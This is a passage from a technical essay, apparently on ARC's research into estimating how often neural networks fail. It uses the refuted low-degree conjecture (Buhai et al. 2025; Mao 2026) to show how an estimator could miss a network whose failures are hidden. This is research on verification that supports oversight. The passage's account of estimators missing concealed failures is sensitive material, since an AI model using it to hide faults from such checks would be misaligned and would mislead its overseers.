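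The train-and-explain version of the matching sampling principle is closer to practice because it averages over runs of an actual training algorithm. But someone who deploys a model deploys one network, and the average may hide an error in the estimate for that network. Suppose 1 in 1,000 training runs gives a network that fails openly on half of its inputs, another 1 in 1,000 gives a network whose failures are hidden, and the rest give networks that never fail. The estimator has time for a million runs and is exactly right about every network except those with hidden failures, for which it returns 0.

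The principle allows this as long as the hidden network fails on no more than about one input in 2,000. The limit on the error is proportional to the average variance, and nearly all of that variance comes from the openly faulty networks. Ordinary sampling would find about 500 failures in the hidden network in the same time, because sampling's guarantee covers every network separately. PAC learning also relies on a fixed distribution, but that distribution describes the cases the learner will face, whereas we care most about a network that our distribution almost never produces.

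### A trusted rule that failed

Researchers who study average-case problems have recently seen how a rule that works on typical examples can fail. They often ask whether an efficient algorithm can distinguish pure noise from noise with a hidden pattern. They can't settle this with NP-hardness, so they used low-degree polynomials as a stand-in for all efficient algorithms.

In a graph with 1,000 vertices, where a coin flip decides whether each pair is connected, the number of edges has a standard deviation of about 353. If someone then connects every pair among 100 of the vertices, this adds about 2,475 edges, or 7 standard deviations, so we can detect it by counting edges. With 20 vertices, it adds only about 95 edges, or 0.27 standard deviations. The number of edges is a polynomial of degree 1 in the variables that record which pairs are connected, and the number of triangles has degree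 3. The low-degree advantage is the largest shift, in standard deviations, of any polynomial up to a given degree.

In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if this advantage stays bounded up to a degree somewhat above log n, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect the pattern. He required the pure noise to be independent coin flips and the pattern to have no preferred labelling of the vertices. The pattern also had to survive some extra noise, which excludes fragile algebraic methods such as solving a system of exact equations.

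*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of uses of the rule, from finding communities in networks to cryptography. It then refutes a general form of the rule, in which a higher degree implies a longer running time. The pattern in its counterexample comes from a random polynomial over a finite number system. If the polynomial has degree m, any m + 1 of its values look like independent random numbers, but together they determine all the rest. Low-degree tests don't detect the pattern, but an error-correcting algorithm can recover the polynomial despite the noise. The algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps, which is far fewer than the rule implied but still more than polynomial.

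*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026), a July preprint, closes that gap. Each vertex in Mao's graphs has a hidden string of bits, and a random algebraic rule connects two vertices according to their strings. Any small set of edges is exactly as random as coin flips. But if we take a small part of the graph's table of connections and add products of its rows as new rows, the columns of the enlarged table satisfy linear relations that pure noise almost never would. For a graph with n vertices, the test takes about n² steps, no more than reading the graph, and it works as long as any noise added to the graph is weak enough.

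The rule still has some value. Buhai and colleagues still accept a vanishing advantage as evidence of hardness, and *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs*, also from July 2026, relies on a version of the rule for "nice" problems. According to Mao, *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) proves that, under a much stronger symmetry condition, if low-degree tests find nothing, the noisy pattern is undetectable. But nobody has found a natural condition that excludes the counterexamples and keeps the problems people care about.

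ARC's estimators for random networks could fail in a similar way, because they track relations among only a few neurons at a time. An estimator that used only a few edges at a time would treat the edges of Mao's graphs as coin flips. But the graphs don't contradict Gowers's principle, because each has a short explanation. Describing a graph by its hidden strings and algebraic rule takes roughly n log n bits, while listing its connections takes about n²/2. The estimator would have to receive this explanation in π, since no low-degree statistic reveals it.
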